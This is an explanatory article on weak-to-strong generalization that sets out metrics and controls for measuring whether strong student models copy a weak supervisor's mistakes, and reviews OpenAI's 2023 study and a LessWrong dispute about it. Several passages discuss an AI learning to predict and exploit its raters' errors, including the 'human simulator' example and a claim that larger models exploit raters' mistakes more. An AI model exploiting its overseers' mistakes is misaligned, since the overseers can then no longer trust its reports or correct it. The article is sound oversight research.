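# Measuring how much strong students copy weak supervisors' mistakes

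## What is being measured, and why accuracy alone does not show it

Weak-to-strong learning means training a capable machine learning model, the strong student, on labels from a less capable model or person, the weak supervisor. Some of these labels are wrong, so the student may learn the task, the supervisor's mistakes, or some of both. AI safety researchers care which it learns because people may one day be the weak supervisors of AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying the problem with pairs of existing models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that later work has adopted this design.

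### Three models and one score

Burns and colleagues split a dataset in half. They finetune (train further) a small pretrained language model on the first half, using the task's correct answers, and this model is the weak supervisor. Its predictions on the second half are the weak labels, which are soft if they keep the supervisor's probability for each answer and hard if they keep only its most probable answer. The strong student is a large pretrained model finetuned on the weak labels. Another copy of the large model, finetuned on correct labels, is the ground-truth-trained student. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, a rough estimate of what the large model can do when its labels are right. All three models then answer the same held-out test items.

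The usual summary is performance gap recovered, or PGR, the fraction of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the weakly trained student covers:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

In an image experiment from the same study, Burns and colleagues built a classifier on top of a newer vision model and trained it on labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of test images, the student on 64.2%, and a student trained on ground-truth labels on 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, so PGR is 41.5%.

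PGR depends on the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling as well as on the student's gain. A smaller student in that experiment reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was 57.8%, higher than the larger student's despite a smaller gain. If the supervisor is already close to the ceiling, there is no gap worth recovering. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the setup with openly available models, excluded four of its 25 datasets because every model was nearly perfect on them.

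PGR is still the main number reported in this line of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days, and a group of AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days. A PGR of 0.97 limits how many mistakes the student can still be making, but it doesn't show whether they are the supervisor's mistakes.

That matters because training rewards the student for matching the labels, and the truth affects its score only so far as the labels contain it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described the danger with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond and answers questions about whether it is still there. People label its training examples by watching video. One possible model, the "direct translator", reports what the system has worked out about the diamond. Another, the "human simulator",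 predicts what a person who saw the video would say. The two give identical answers when the labellers are right, but when a labeller errs, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the error. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels would end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. *Trust Functions* (2026) lists inherited systematic mistakes among theorists' explanations for why weakly trained students still fall short of their ceilings.

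However, a strong student may not copy its supervisor's mistakes. A large pretrained model already represents many tasks well, so it may learn the right answer more easily than a smaller model's quirks. EleutherAI explains this in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a stronger prior on the truth. Which effect is stronger in a given case has to be tested, and accuracy is a poor way to test it.

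### The two-by-two table

The better instrument is older than language models. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, wanted to know how much the members of a team of classifiers differ, and they started from a table that sorts every test item by whether each of two classifiers got it right. With the supervisor and the student as the pair, and each letter standing for a share of all test items, the table is:

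| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | a | b |
| Supervisor wrong | c | d |

Let a be the share of items that both supervisor and student get right, b the share only the supervisor gets right, c the share only the student gets right, and d the share both get wrong. Supervisor accuracy is a + b and student accuracy is a + c. Because the four shares sum to one, the two accuracies determine all of them only if one share is also known. If the supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student on 75%, d could be anywhere from 0% to 25%.

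Three more quantities measure how often the student's answers match the supervisor's. Agreement is the share of all test items on which the two give the same answer. Agreement on supervisor-correct items is that share among items the supervisor gets right, or a / (a + b). Agreement on supervisor errors is that share among items the supervisor gets wrong, which equals d / (c + d) if the task has two possible answers.

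All of these measures use questions outside the student's training set, so they do not test whether the student memorised wrong labels. A student that often agrees with the supervisor's errors is giving the same wrong answers to questions whose weak labels it never saw. To measure this, researchers have to save the supervisor's predictions on the test set as well as on the student's training data, as Burns and colleagues did.

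Here is an invented case: a two-answer task, a supervisor with 70% accuracy, and two students with 75% each.

| Share of all items | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (a) | 65% | 55% |
| Only the student wrong (b) | 5% | 15% |
| Only the supervisor wrong (c) | 10% | 20% |
| Both wrong (d) | 20% | 10% |
| Student accuracy (a + c) | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement (a + d) | 85% | 65% |
| Agreement on supervisor-correct items | 93% | 79% |
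| Agreement on supervisor errors | 67% | 33% |

If the ceiling is 90%, both students have a PGR of 25%, and no accuracy-based score can separate them. But student A repeats two thirds of the supervisor's errors and adds few of its own. Student B corrects two thirds of those errors, then loses most of the gain by getting items wrong that the supervisor had right.

The difference matters when the supervisor is also the only available judge of the student's work. The supervisor will mark an answer correct whenever it matches its own, so it will score student A at 85% and student B at 65%, although both are 75% accurate. It will miss A's errors on the 20% of items that both get wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same mechanism when one language model grades another. Shared wrong answers count as right, and the judge overrates models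 less accurate than itself. Burns and colleagues also conjecture that if two strong models are equally good at the task, the one better at imitating the labels will generalize less desirably under plain training.

The table also helps explain how students can overtake their teachers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises the question of how a student with 60% accuracy, trained on a teacher with 70%, could reach 75%, which seems odd if one looks only at accuracy. In the table, a student is more accurate than its supervisor whenever c is larger than b, meaning that it corrects more of the supervisor's errors than it introduces of its own. For student A, c is 10% and b is 5%; for student B, they are 20% and 15%.

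Plain agreement is less informative than the split version because it combines a and d. A flawless student would agree with this supervisor on exactly 70% of items, all of them items the supervisor got right. A student that agrees with the supervisor on every item has the supervisor's accuracy, so its PGR is zero. But a student can also match the supervisor's accuracy, and so have a PGR of zero, while making quite different mistakes.

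### Recovering the share that both get wrong

Papers often publish accuracies and overall agreement without the split. On two-answer tasks a reader can work out the missing cell. Agreement is a + d. Subtract student accuracy, a + c, and what remains is d − c. Add the supervisor's error rate, c + d, and the c's cancel, leaving 2d. Hence:

share both get wrong = (agreement − student accuracy + 1 − supervisor accuracy) / 2

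For student A this gives (0.85 − 0.75 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20, and for student B (0.65 − 0.75 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.10, as in the table. Dividing by the supervisor's error rate of 0.30 again gives 67% and 33%. Agreement minus student accuracy equals d − c, so agreement is higher than student accuracy exactly when the student is also wrong on more than half of the supervisor's errors.

Kuncheva and Whitaker call d the double-fault measure. It is a share of all items, so a supervisor that makes more errors can raise it even if the student's behavior does not change. Agreement on supervisor errors removes this effect by dividing d by the supervisor's error rate.

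A few things can spoil the calculation:

- The formula only adds and subtracts, so it works on means over several tasks, provided that all three means cover the same tasks with the same weights. It can fail on medians, which Burns and colleagues use to summarise accuracy over 22 language tasks, because the median agreement and the median accuracy may come from different tasks.
- Dividing the average d by the average error rate gives a pooled rate, which need not equal the mean of the task-by-task rates. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), which applies the same table to groups of language models, met this problem with a related ratio. There the mean of the ratios and the ratio of the means differed by as much as 0.089.
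- Rounding adds up. If all three inputs are whole percentages, d can be off by three quarters of a point, which becomes roughly 2.5 points after division by an error rate of 30%.
- The inputs must be accuracies. EleutherAI scores its models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, and that number does not fit into the formula.

### Two answers and many

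A two-answer task has only one wrong answer, so a student that is wrong where the supervisor is wrong has always given the same answer as the supervisor. This is true of most tasks in Burns and colleagues' study, because they converted all their language datasets to two-answer form. They turned each multiple-choice question into several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer and asking whether that answer is correct. In their chess task, however, the model has to produce the best move, so the student and supervisor can both be wrong but choose different moves.

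When a task has more than two possible answers, d includes both items where the student and supervisor give the same wrong answer and items where they give different wrong answers. Only the first kind counts as agreement on supervisor errors. For example, student C has 75% accuracy on a four-answer task, again with a 70%-accurate supervisor. Both are wrong on 20% of items, and on 12% of items they pick the same wrong option. Student C is therefore wrong on 67% of the supervisor's errors, like student A, but agrees with the supervisor on only 40% of them. The recovery formula is misleading here. Overall agreement is 77%, so the formula returns 16%, which is the 12% of items with identical mistakes plus half of the 8% with different ones.

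Two models may both get an item wrong only because it is hard, but they are less likely to choose the same wrong option out of three or nine by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore count only items that both models get wrong, and measure how often their wrong answers match. For student C, this would be 12 out of 20, or 60%. Across pairs drawn from 71 language models on the Helm leaderboard, a public collection of test results, the average was also about 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

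Even those baselines may be too simple, because models have habits such as favouring an option for its position in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) controls for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which keeps the model's habits but breaks the link to particular questions. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 still shared more wrong answers with each of three Anthropic models than it did after shuffling, clearly so with two of them. The sample was only 46 questions, and gpt-4.1 and the third model missed just 12 of the same questions.

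### Agreement between models that never met

Student A's 67% is consistent with copying but does not establish it. Kim and colleagues used existing answers and trained none of their models on another's labels. On Helm, 97.5% of model pairs matched on their errors more often than random choice would predict, and more accurate models matched more. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. Shared training data, an undisclosed common ancestor, or questions that mislead any capable reader could explain some of this. A strong student will make such errors regardless of who labels its data.

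Researchers on knowledge distillation, in which a student learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, had already encountered this problem. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes fidelity, how well the student matches the teacher, from generalization, how well the student predicts the truth on new data. It gives the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The second and third must agree on at least 70% of items, while the first and third can agree on at most 60%. Because the models were trained independently, this higher agreement is not evidence that the second learned from the third.

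Stanton and colleagues control for this by training another student in the same way from an independent teacher, then checking how often it agrees with the original teacher. If it agrees about as often as the original student does, the agreement comes from both students generalizing well. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise reports fidelity as a difference from a baseline student trained on the same amount of data. Weak-to-strong experiments already include a student that could serve as the control. It is trained on ground truth and never sees the supervisor's labels, but it may still give some of the supervisor's wrong answers.

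## Agreement on supervisor errors in OpenAI's 2023 study

Burns and colleagues introduced agreement on supervisor errors to weak-to-strong research in a December 2023 study, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. Their models are old now but suit the question well. All are base models, trained only to predict text, and share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest, so Burns and colleagues could train larger and larger students on the same supervisor's labels.

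The study used three kinds of task. The third, reward modelling, is predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. OpenAI used such models to train ChatGPT. The table gives the setup and the PGR under plain training, in which the student learns to match the weak labels.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts | One of two answers, on 22 datasets | The best next move | The preferred reply of two |
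| Weak labels | Soft | Hard | Soft |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| PGR | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models are close in size | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

### What the agreement curves show

Under plain training, students' agreement with their supervisors was high, often noticeably higher than the supervisors' own accuracy. Burns and colleagues saw this pattern on all three kinds of task and at every model size, and concluded that the students were imitating some of the supervisors' errors.

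In the two-by-two table, agreement is higher than supervisor accuracy when d is larger than b, meaning that more of the student's errors fall on items the supervisor got wrong than on items it got right. This can happen even if the student copies nothing. For example, a supervisor might be right on 70% of items, and a student trained on correct labels might be right on 90%. If all of the student's mistakes fall on items that the supervisor also missed, the two agree on 80% of items, ten points above the supervisor's accuracy.

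Surprisingly, larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller students did, especially on items the supervisor got wrong. Overall agreement also fell with student size on chess and reward modelling. The trend persisted when Burns and colleagues measured agreement using cross-entropy, which accounts for the probability the student gives each answer, instead of counting matching answers.

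They had reason to expect the opposite, because a larger model has more capacity to match the weak labels, errors included. They also say that they did not use early stopping, which means halting training before a model has fitted its labels as closely as it can. (Their appendix does describe early stopping for the language tasks, but it used accuracy on held-out weak labels to choose the stopping point, which should favour imitation if anything.)

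On a two-answer task, a student that disagrees with a supervisor's error must give the correct answer, so agreement on errors falls exactly as accuracy on those questions rises. Larger models would probably answer more of those questions correctly whoever labelled their data, so some of the drop in agreement may come from larger models making fewer errors of their own. Other researchers have since disputed how many of the supervisor's errors the students copied. Burns and colleagues published the agreement results as curves without a table of values, so the direction of the trend is much more certain than any number read off them.

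### Why a capable student might imitate badly

Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when there is relatively little finetuning data. A large model may have no existing feature that matches a small model's shortcuts. If so, the outcome should depend on how easy the errors are to imitate. They later tested this with artificial errors.

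"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" cites a related finding from knowledge distillation. Furlanello and colleagues in 2018, and later Stanton and colleagues, reported that models are surprisingly bad at fitting other models' predictions, even when they have enough capacity to do so. The parallel is imperfect because Furlanello and colleagues' students started from random weights and could also learn from correct labels. A weakly supervised student has only the weak labels and whatever it learned in pretraining.

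*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that the condition about limited data matters. It varied the amount of teacher output used to train student language models from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens (pieces of words). A student larger than its teacher could predict text better than the teacher, but only when data was limited. With enough data, the student's prediction error rose again until it matched the teacher's. The paper's explanation is that a larger student can represent the teacher's function, and will reproduce it once it has seen the teacher's output on enough of the possible inputs. This fits the expectation that unlimited weak labels would lead to perfect imitation, but it doesn't explain why the student does better than the teacher before that point.

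Burns and colleagues are also wary of extending the result to people supervising more capable AI systems. Their students did not learn to imitate small language models during pretraining, whereas future systems will have learned a great deal about what people think and say, and so may reproduce a human supervisor's errors much more easily. Burns and colleagues call this difference "imitation saliency" and warn that it may make their results look too good.

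Lower agreement also doesn't necessarily mean better learning. In chess, agreement generally fell as the students grew, but with the smallest supervisors, student accuracy stayed roughly flat. A student that stops copying a wrong move may play another wrong one. Burns and colleagues saw something similar when they added random noise to the weak labels. The students matched the supervisor less well, especially early in training, but they didn't end up more accurate.

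In chess, some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than a model of the same size with no finetuning. That model never saw the weak labels, so training on them must have done harm. This is rare evidence of damage that shared errors cannot explain, but it doesn't show whether the new mistakes were the supervisor's own.

### The confidence loss

If plain training teaches the student to copy, one remedy is to reward it for keeping its own answer. Burns and colleagues did this with an extra term in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a single two-answer item, the loss is:

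loss = (1 − α) × CE(s, w) + α × CE(s, h)

- s is the probability that the student gives to the first answer, say "yes".
- w is the weak label, the supervisor's probability for "yes".
- h is the student's own prediction rounded to certainty. It is 1 if s is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half the items in each training batch are above it, because their datasets contain the two answers in equal numbers.
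- CE is cross-entropy, here a penalty that is smallest when s equals the target that follows it.
- α is the weight on the student's own prediction. It starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The two terms can be merged into one, CE(s, (1 − α)w + αh), so the student learns from a weighted average of the weak label and its own rounded prediction. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold, so h is 1. Plain training moves the student towards 0.2, and so towards "no". With α at 0.5, the target becomes 0.6, so the student should become less sure but still answer "yes". With α at 0.75, the target equals the student's current prediction of 0.8, so the loss no longer moves that prediction.

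Once α reaches 0.5, the target for an item above the threshold can't fall below 0.5, however confident the supervisor is, so it is important that α starts low and rises slowly. When α is only 0.1, the target in this example is 0.28, which is still determined mostly by the supervisor's label. The student can therefore learn the task from the weak labels before the loss begins to preserve its disagreements with them.

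The formula doesn't identify which weak labels are wrong. It weakens the influence of correct and incorrect labels equally, and it would reinforce the student's own mistakes if the student were usually wrong when it disagreed with the supervisor. The results on the language tasks are therefore informative, because agreement fell mainly where the supervisor was wrong, and the students' disagreements were mostly with wrong answers.

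In a few of the most successful settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, meaning the student matched the true answers more often than the labels it had trained on. The two-by-two table implies that it also correctly answered more than half of the items that the supervisor got wrong.

The confidence loss also improved accuracy. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training, perhaps because their own answers are not much better than the supervisor's.

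### Accuracy that falls during training

Burns and colleagues found a second sign of copying when they tracked true accuracy during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose at first and then dropped well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so this was not the usual overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples. Burns and colleagues think it was learning the supervisor's errors as a general pattern. Stopping each run at its most accurate point added about 5 points of PGR in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. This isn't possible in practice because it requires the correct answers, and picking the highest point of a noisy curve slightly overstates the gain. The confidence loss reduced the problem on language tasks. For large gaps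 between supervisor and student, using the correct answers instead of the weak labels to decide when to stop added about 15 points under plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

### Later measurements

Later studies have repeated the accuracy results more often than they have reported agreement on supervisor errors separately. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B. The student did better than its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover, but the write-up doesn't report agreement. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, a difference that was not statistically significant. EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues' curves also show little effect at about this scale, so the weak result doesn't contradict theirs.

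Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, also report that strong models overfit to wrong weak labels, in their case on mathematics problems. They found that discarding the wrong labels doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can leave a poorer set of questions and a student that generalizes badly to hard ones. Their main score is again PGR.

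*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) reports that agreement fell from 0.90 for small students to 0.87 for large ones under plain training, and from 0.89 to 0.80 with the confidence loss. The direction matches Burns and colleagues' earlier study, but this is weak support for it. Several of the paper's headline results repeat that study's numbers, including the rise in median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The paper also reports results on reward modelling, although its description of the experiments lists only language tasks and chess. The agreement rates cover all test items, with no separate figure for those the supervisor got wrong.

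Overall agreement can even lead to the wrong conclusion, as figures from Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate. The supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a film review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained text model. Lang and colleagues report error rates separately for negative and positive reviews, so the recovery formula from the previous section can be applied to each group.

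| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Student error rate | 4% | 35% |
| Agreement | 88% | 71% |
| Agreement on supervisor errors (calculated) | about 14% | about 59% |

The student agreed with the rule more often on negative reviews but repeated far fewer of the rule's errors there. The calculated values are rough because each published student figure is the worst of five training runs. Still, the contrast is large, and it occurs within one experiment, with one rule and one kind of student.

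*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* splits the test items more directly, by whether the supervisor was right and whether the student trained on ground-truth labels was right. It covers 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the original language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion, and all the students trained with the confidence loss.

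The most useful items are those where the supervisor and the student trained on ground truth gave different answers. When only the student trained on ground truth was right, the weakly trained student gave the right answer 71.9% of the time on average and the supervisor's wrong answer the other 28.1%. When only the supervisor was right, the weakly trained student agreed with it 42.2% of the time. The weakly trained student therefore followed the supervisor more often when the supervisor was right, but it still made a fair number of errors that the same model had avoided when trained on correct labels. Some of those errors may come from chance differences between the two training runs, and plain training might have produced more of them.

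The 28.1% excludes every item that both the supervisor and the ground-truth-trained student got wrong. The supervisors' average accuracy was 79.2%, so they missed 20.8% of items. The study also estimates a combined ceiling of 89.2%. If that is the share of items that at least one of the two models got right, then both were wrong on 10.8%, or about half of the supervisors' errors. The ground-truth-trained students gave those same wrong answers without seeing any weak labels.

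## A dispute over how many errors were copied

Users of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, disagreed about how many of the supervisors' errors the students in OpenAI's study had copied. In 2024 a member posted *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue between Simplicia, who is cautiously hopeful about current ways of training AI systems to behave well, and Doomimir, who expects them to end in disaster. One of their disagreements is about errors in training labels. Doomimir thinks that an AI system trained on people's ratings of its answers will learn to exploit the raters' mistakes. Simplicia replies that neural networks often learn a task well even when many of their labels are wrong.

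In the comments on the dialogue, a reader on Simplicia's side cited Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students trained on the same supervisor's labels were more accurate, and took this as evidence that labelling mistakes are not obviously fatal. A reader on Doomimir's side replied with an estimate based on the same study's graphs. He was probably johnswentworth, whom a later reviewer of the dialogue credits with continuing Doomimir's argument there.

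### The estimate

Doomimir's defender read three values off the graphs for the language tasks. The supervisor was right on about 60% of items. The student agreed with the supervisor on about 90% of those items, and on about 70% of the items the supervisor got wrong. He chose 70% from the middle of a wide range, because agreement on the wrong items depends heavily on the size of the student.

With these values, the student is wrong on 10% of the 60% of items that the supervisor gets right, or 6% of all items. He put these errors down to the student "just being dumb". The student is also wrong on 70% of the 40% that the supervisor gets wrong, or 28% of all items. He attributed all of these errors to "overfitting to weak supervision", meaning that the student had learned to predict the supervisor's mistakes. They account for 28 of the student's 34 percentage points of error, or 82%. He concluded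 that learning the supervisor's errors was already the main obstacle to better accuracy.

The arithmetic is right, and the result doesn't depend much on the rough reading of the graph. If the student agreed with only 50% of the supervisor's errors, those shared errors would make up 20 of the student's 26 points of error, or 77%. However, the three values come from separate graphs and may not describe any one student. Elsewhere in the comments, he said he had not put much care into the analysis.

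Simplicia's defender replied that the graph shows larger students agreeing with fewer of the supervisor's errors, so the supervisor's mistakes matter less as the student grows. This is consistent with the estimate, because a student can repeat 70% of its supervisor's errors even if each larger student repeats fewer.

The trend also may not continue. Another commenter expected that larger students of a fixed supervisor would rarely do worse on typical tasks, provided that researchers stop training at the right moment. But the commenter added that this depends on how quickly models of different sizes learn the task and how quickly they learn to predict the supervisor's errors. Accuracy could fall if larger models get better at predicting errors faster than they get better at the task. Doomimir's defender said he had heard from people who train models on human ratings that larger models do exploit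 raters' mistakes more.

### Errors the student would have made anyway

A further reply showed that the 28 points could not all be attributed to copying. That attribution assumes the student would otherwise have been right on every item the supervisor got wrong, but two models trained on correct labels will still share some errors, because some items are hard for both and because the models have traits in common.

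The reply used the case where supervisor and student are about the same size, which is where they agreed most. A student of that size trained on correct labels would be much like the supervisor and make much the same mistakes, so high agreement there is very little evidence of copying. The reply attributed the lower agreement of larger students to their greater ability, which weakens the argument that Simplicia's defender drew from the trend.

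I think the same-size argument is slightly overstated, since finetuning one model on two different datasets doesn't produce identical mistakes. A student trained on the supervisor's labels could still repeat more of the supervisor's errors than the same model trained on correct labels. But the main objection holds, because the baseline for the 70% should be the same student's figure after training on correct labels, and the estimate used a baseline of zero.

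The estimate also counted every error on items the supervisor got right as the student's own, but attributed every error on the other items to copying. If the student's own error rate were 10% on both groups, its own errors would account for 4 of the 28 points, leaving 24 for copying. Even 24 is probably too high, because the items the supervisor got wrong are likely to be harder than the rest.

As the reply noted, the agreement graph doesn't include the ground-truth-trained student, so it can't settle how much the weak labels held the weakly supervised student back. Another graph in the study gives the ground-truth-trained student's accuracy, but this only sets limits. If that accuracy were 79%, the ground-truth-trained student would be wrong on 21% of items, so it could share at most 21 of the 28 points of error and must have avoided at least 7. It might also share none of them, in which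 case it avoided all 28. Narrowing this range requires both students' answers to each item.

### Excess agreement

The objection suggests a measurement. Researchers can count how often the ground-truth-trained student gives the supervisor's wrong answers anyway, provided that it trained on the same items in the same way. Then:

excess agreement = agreement on supervisor errors for the weakly trained student − the same figure for the ground-truth-trained student

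To continue the example, suppose the ground-truth-trained student agrees with 45% of the supervisor's errors, an invented number. Since those errors cover 40% of all items, 18 of the 28 points are shared error and 10 are excess. As a share of the supervisor's errors, excess agreement is 70% minus 45%, or 25 points. Suppose this student also gets 5% of the supervisor-correct items wrong, which gives it the 79% accuracy assumed above.

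| Share of all items | Trained on weak labels | Trained on correct labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong where the supervisor is wrong | 28% | 18% | 10 points |
| Wrong where the supervisor is right | 6% | 3% | 3 points |
| All errors | 34% | 21% | 13 points |

On these numbers, the weak labels lower the student's accuracy by 13 points. The other 21 points of error would remain even with perfect labels, so the student's own limits would cause more error than the supervisor's mistakes. But 10 of the 13 points that better labels could recover are on items the supervisor got wrong. If the student trained on ground truth agreed with only 10% of the supervisor's errors, the two would share only 4 points of error and the original conclusion would still hold.

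*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* provides figures for a rough version of this calculation. The ground-truth-trained students appear to have made about 52% of the supervisors' errors themselves, and the weakly trained students repeated 28.1% of the rest, or about 13.5% of all the supervisors' errors. Excess agreement can't be higher than 13.5%, and it would be lower if the weakly trained students corrected any of the 52%. Shared error therefore seems several times larger than excess agreement. However, these figures are averages over many tasks and come from students trained with the confidence loss.

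Excess agreement is a net figure, new errors minus corrections. In the invented example of 1,000 test items, the supervisor gets 400 wrong. The student trained on ground truth misses 180 of those 400, and the weakly trained student misses 280. The difference of 100 could come from 100 new errors and no corrections, or from 130 new errors and 30 corrections. Any two training runs would produce different results on some items, even with identical labels. Training a second ground-truth student with a different random seed shows how many.

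A positive result doesn't establish copying either. A weakly trained student that learned nothing and answered by tossing a coin would be wrong on half of the supervisor's errors, compared with 45% for the ground-truth-trained student. Its excess agreement would be 5 points, although it had copied nothing. Separating copying from a general loss of accuracy takes further controls.

### Training on random errors

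In one control, researchers train a copy of the student on the correct labels for the same training items, after flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisor's error rate, here 40%. This copy suffers the general harm of bad labels, but it can't learn which kinds of item the supervisor gets wrong.

Suppose the noise-trained student is wrong on 55% of the supervisor's errors, or 22% of all items. Then 4 of the 10 excess points are general harm. The other 6 depend on which items the supervisor got wrong, so they are better evidence of copying.

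This control could help test explanations such as Shi and colleagues' claim that strong models overfit because they can fit wrong labels. If the students are fitting a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes, they should repeat more of those mistakes on new items than students trained on noise do. If the labels only lower accuracy in general, both groups should repeat about the same number.

The harm from random errors depends on the amount of data, a point the LessWrong commenters also argued about. They were discussing experiments by Rolnick and colleagues in which image classifiers learned well from very noisy labels. Doomimir's defender pointed out that the correct label was still the most common one. When a wrong label became equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. Someone objected in another comment that accuracy had also fallen while correct labels were in the majority.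 One possible explanation suggested there was that the networks had too little data to learn to ignore the noise.

Both points apply to the control. With 40% of labels flipped at random, the right answer still has a 60–40 majority on every kind of question. Given enough data, the noise-trained student should do nearly as well as one trained on ground truth, so the control will subtract almost nothing. With little data, random errors may do more damage than the supervisor's, so the control can hide real copying. The noise-trained student therefore needs the same number of training items as the weakly trained one, and a result at one dataset size may not hold at another.

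Soft labels cause a different problem, because a supervisor is often less confident when it is wrong, and its confidence then indicates which labels are more reliable. Hard labels flipped at random lack this information, so they may do more harm for a reason unrelated to which items are mislabeled. Researchers can avoid this by using hard labels for both students. Alternatively, they can take the probability that the supervisor gave to the correct answer on each training item and shuffle these probabilities among the items. This keeps the error rate and the mix of confidence the same but distributes the errors at random.

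The direction of the errors also matters. If a supervisor answers "yes" too often, a student may learn the same bias. Random flips in both directions will not reproduce that bias, so it counts as copying, which seems right if the student learned it from the supervisor. If the flips matched the supervisor's error rates separately for "yes" and "no" items, they would reproduce the bias, and subtracting their effect would leave only what the student learned about particular kinds of item.

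Stanton and colleagues' control is a student trained by an independent teacher. It avoids some of these problems because another model's errors are more realistic than random flips. But two weak supervisors may make the same mistakes on hard questions. A student could then learn those mistakes from either one, and the control would subtract errors that the student actually copied.

### Comparing the rise in error

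A second comparison, which needs no extra training, measures whether weak labels raise the student's error rate more on items the supervisor gets wrong than on items it gets right. In the example, the error rate rises 25 points on items the supervisor gets wrong (from 45% to 70%) and 5 points on items it gets right (from 5% to 10%), a difference of 20 points. If the weak labels had only made the student less accurate overall, the two rises should have been similar.

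This handles the coin-tossing student well. Its error rate rises by 5 points on items the supervisor got wrong and by 45 points on items the supervisor got right, whereas copying would raise it more on the items the supervisor got wrong.

However, the comparison assumes that general harm adds the same number of points to both groups' error rates, which can be false. Suppose the noise-trained student is wrong on 10% of supervisor-correct items. Its error rate is then 10 points higher than the ground-truth-trained student's on supervisor-wrong items and 5 points higher on supervisor-correct items. The method would yield an estimate of 5 points of copying for a student that never saw the supervisor's labels. This can happen because the supervisor tends to fail on harder items, where the student's answers are less stable and any damage to its training changes more of them.

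The conclusion also depends on the scale. The weakly trained student's error rate doubled on items the supervisor got right but rose by only 56% on items the supervisor got wrong, so comparing ratios leads to the opposite conclusion. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

Researchers can address this problem by comparing the weakly trained student with the noise-trained one. In the example, the weakly trained student's error rate is 15 points higher than the noise-trained student's on supervisor-wrong items and no higher on supervisor-correct ones, which is much stronger evidence of copying. Researchers can also match items by difficulty. To do this, they train several students on correct labels, then compare supervisor-wrong and supervisor-correct items that the same fraction of those students got wrong.

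Imitating the supervisor's correct answers can also inflate the result. A perfect imitator would be wrong on every item the supervisor got wrong and right on every item the supervisor got right. Compared with the student trained on ground truth, its error rate would be 55 points higher on the first group and 5 points lower on the second. The difference between these changes is 60 points, but 5 of them come from copying correct answers. The difference can also understate what a student learned from the supervisor. If the student learns a cruder version of the supervisor's mistaken rule and applies it to items the supervisor got right, its errors rise in both groups. Reporting both changes is safer than reporting only the difference between them.

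### Small samples and mislabelled test items

All these measures depend on the items the supervisor gets wrong, which may be few. If the two students' results are treated as independent samples, an excess agreement of 25 points measured on 400 such items has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. If the supervisor is 90% accurate and the test has 200 items, it gets only 20 wrong, and the margin grows to about 30 points. The same 25-point result would then be compatible with no excess. Comparing the students item by item usually narrows the margin, but it doesn't account for chance differences between training runs, so researchers also need to train each student several times.

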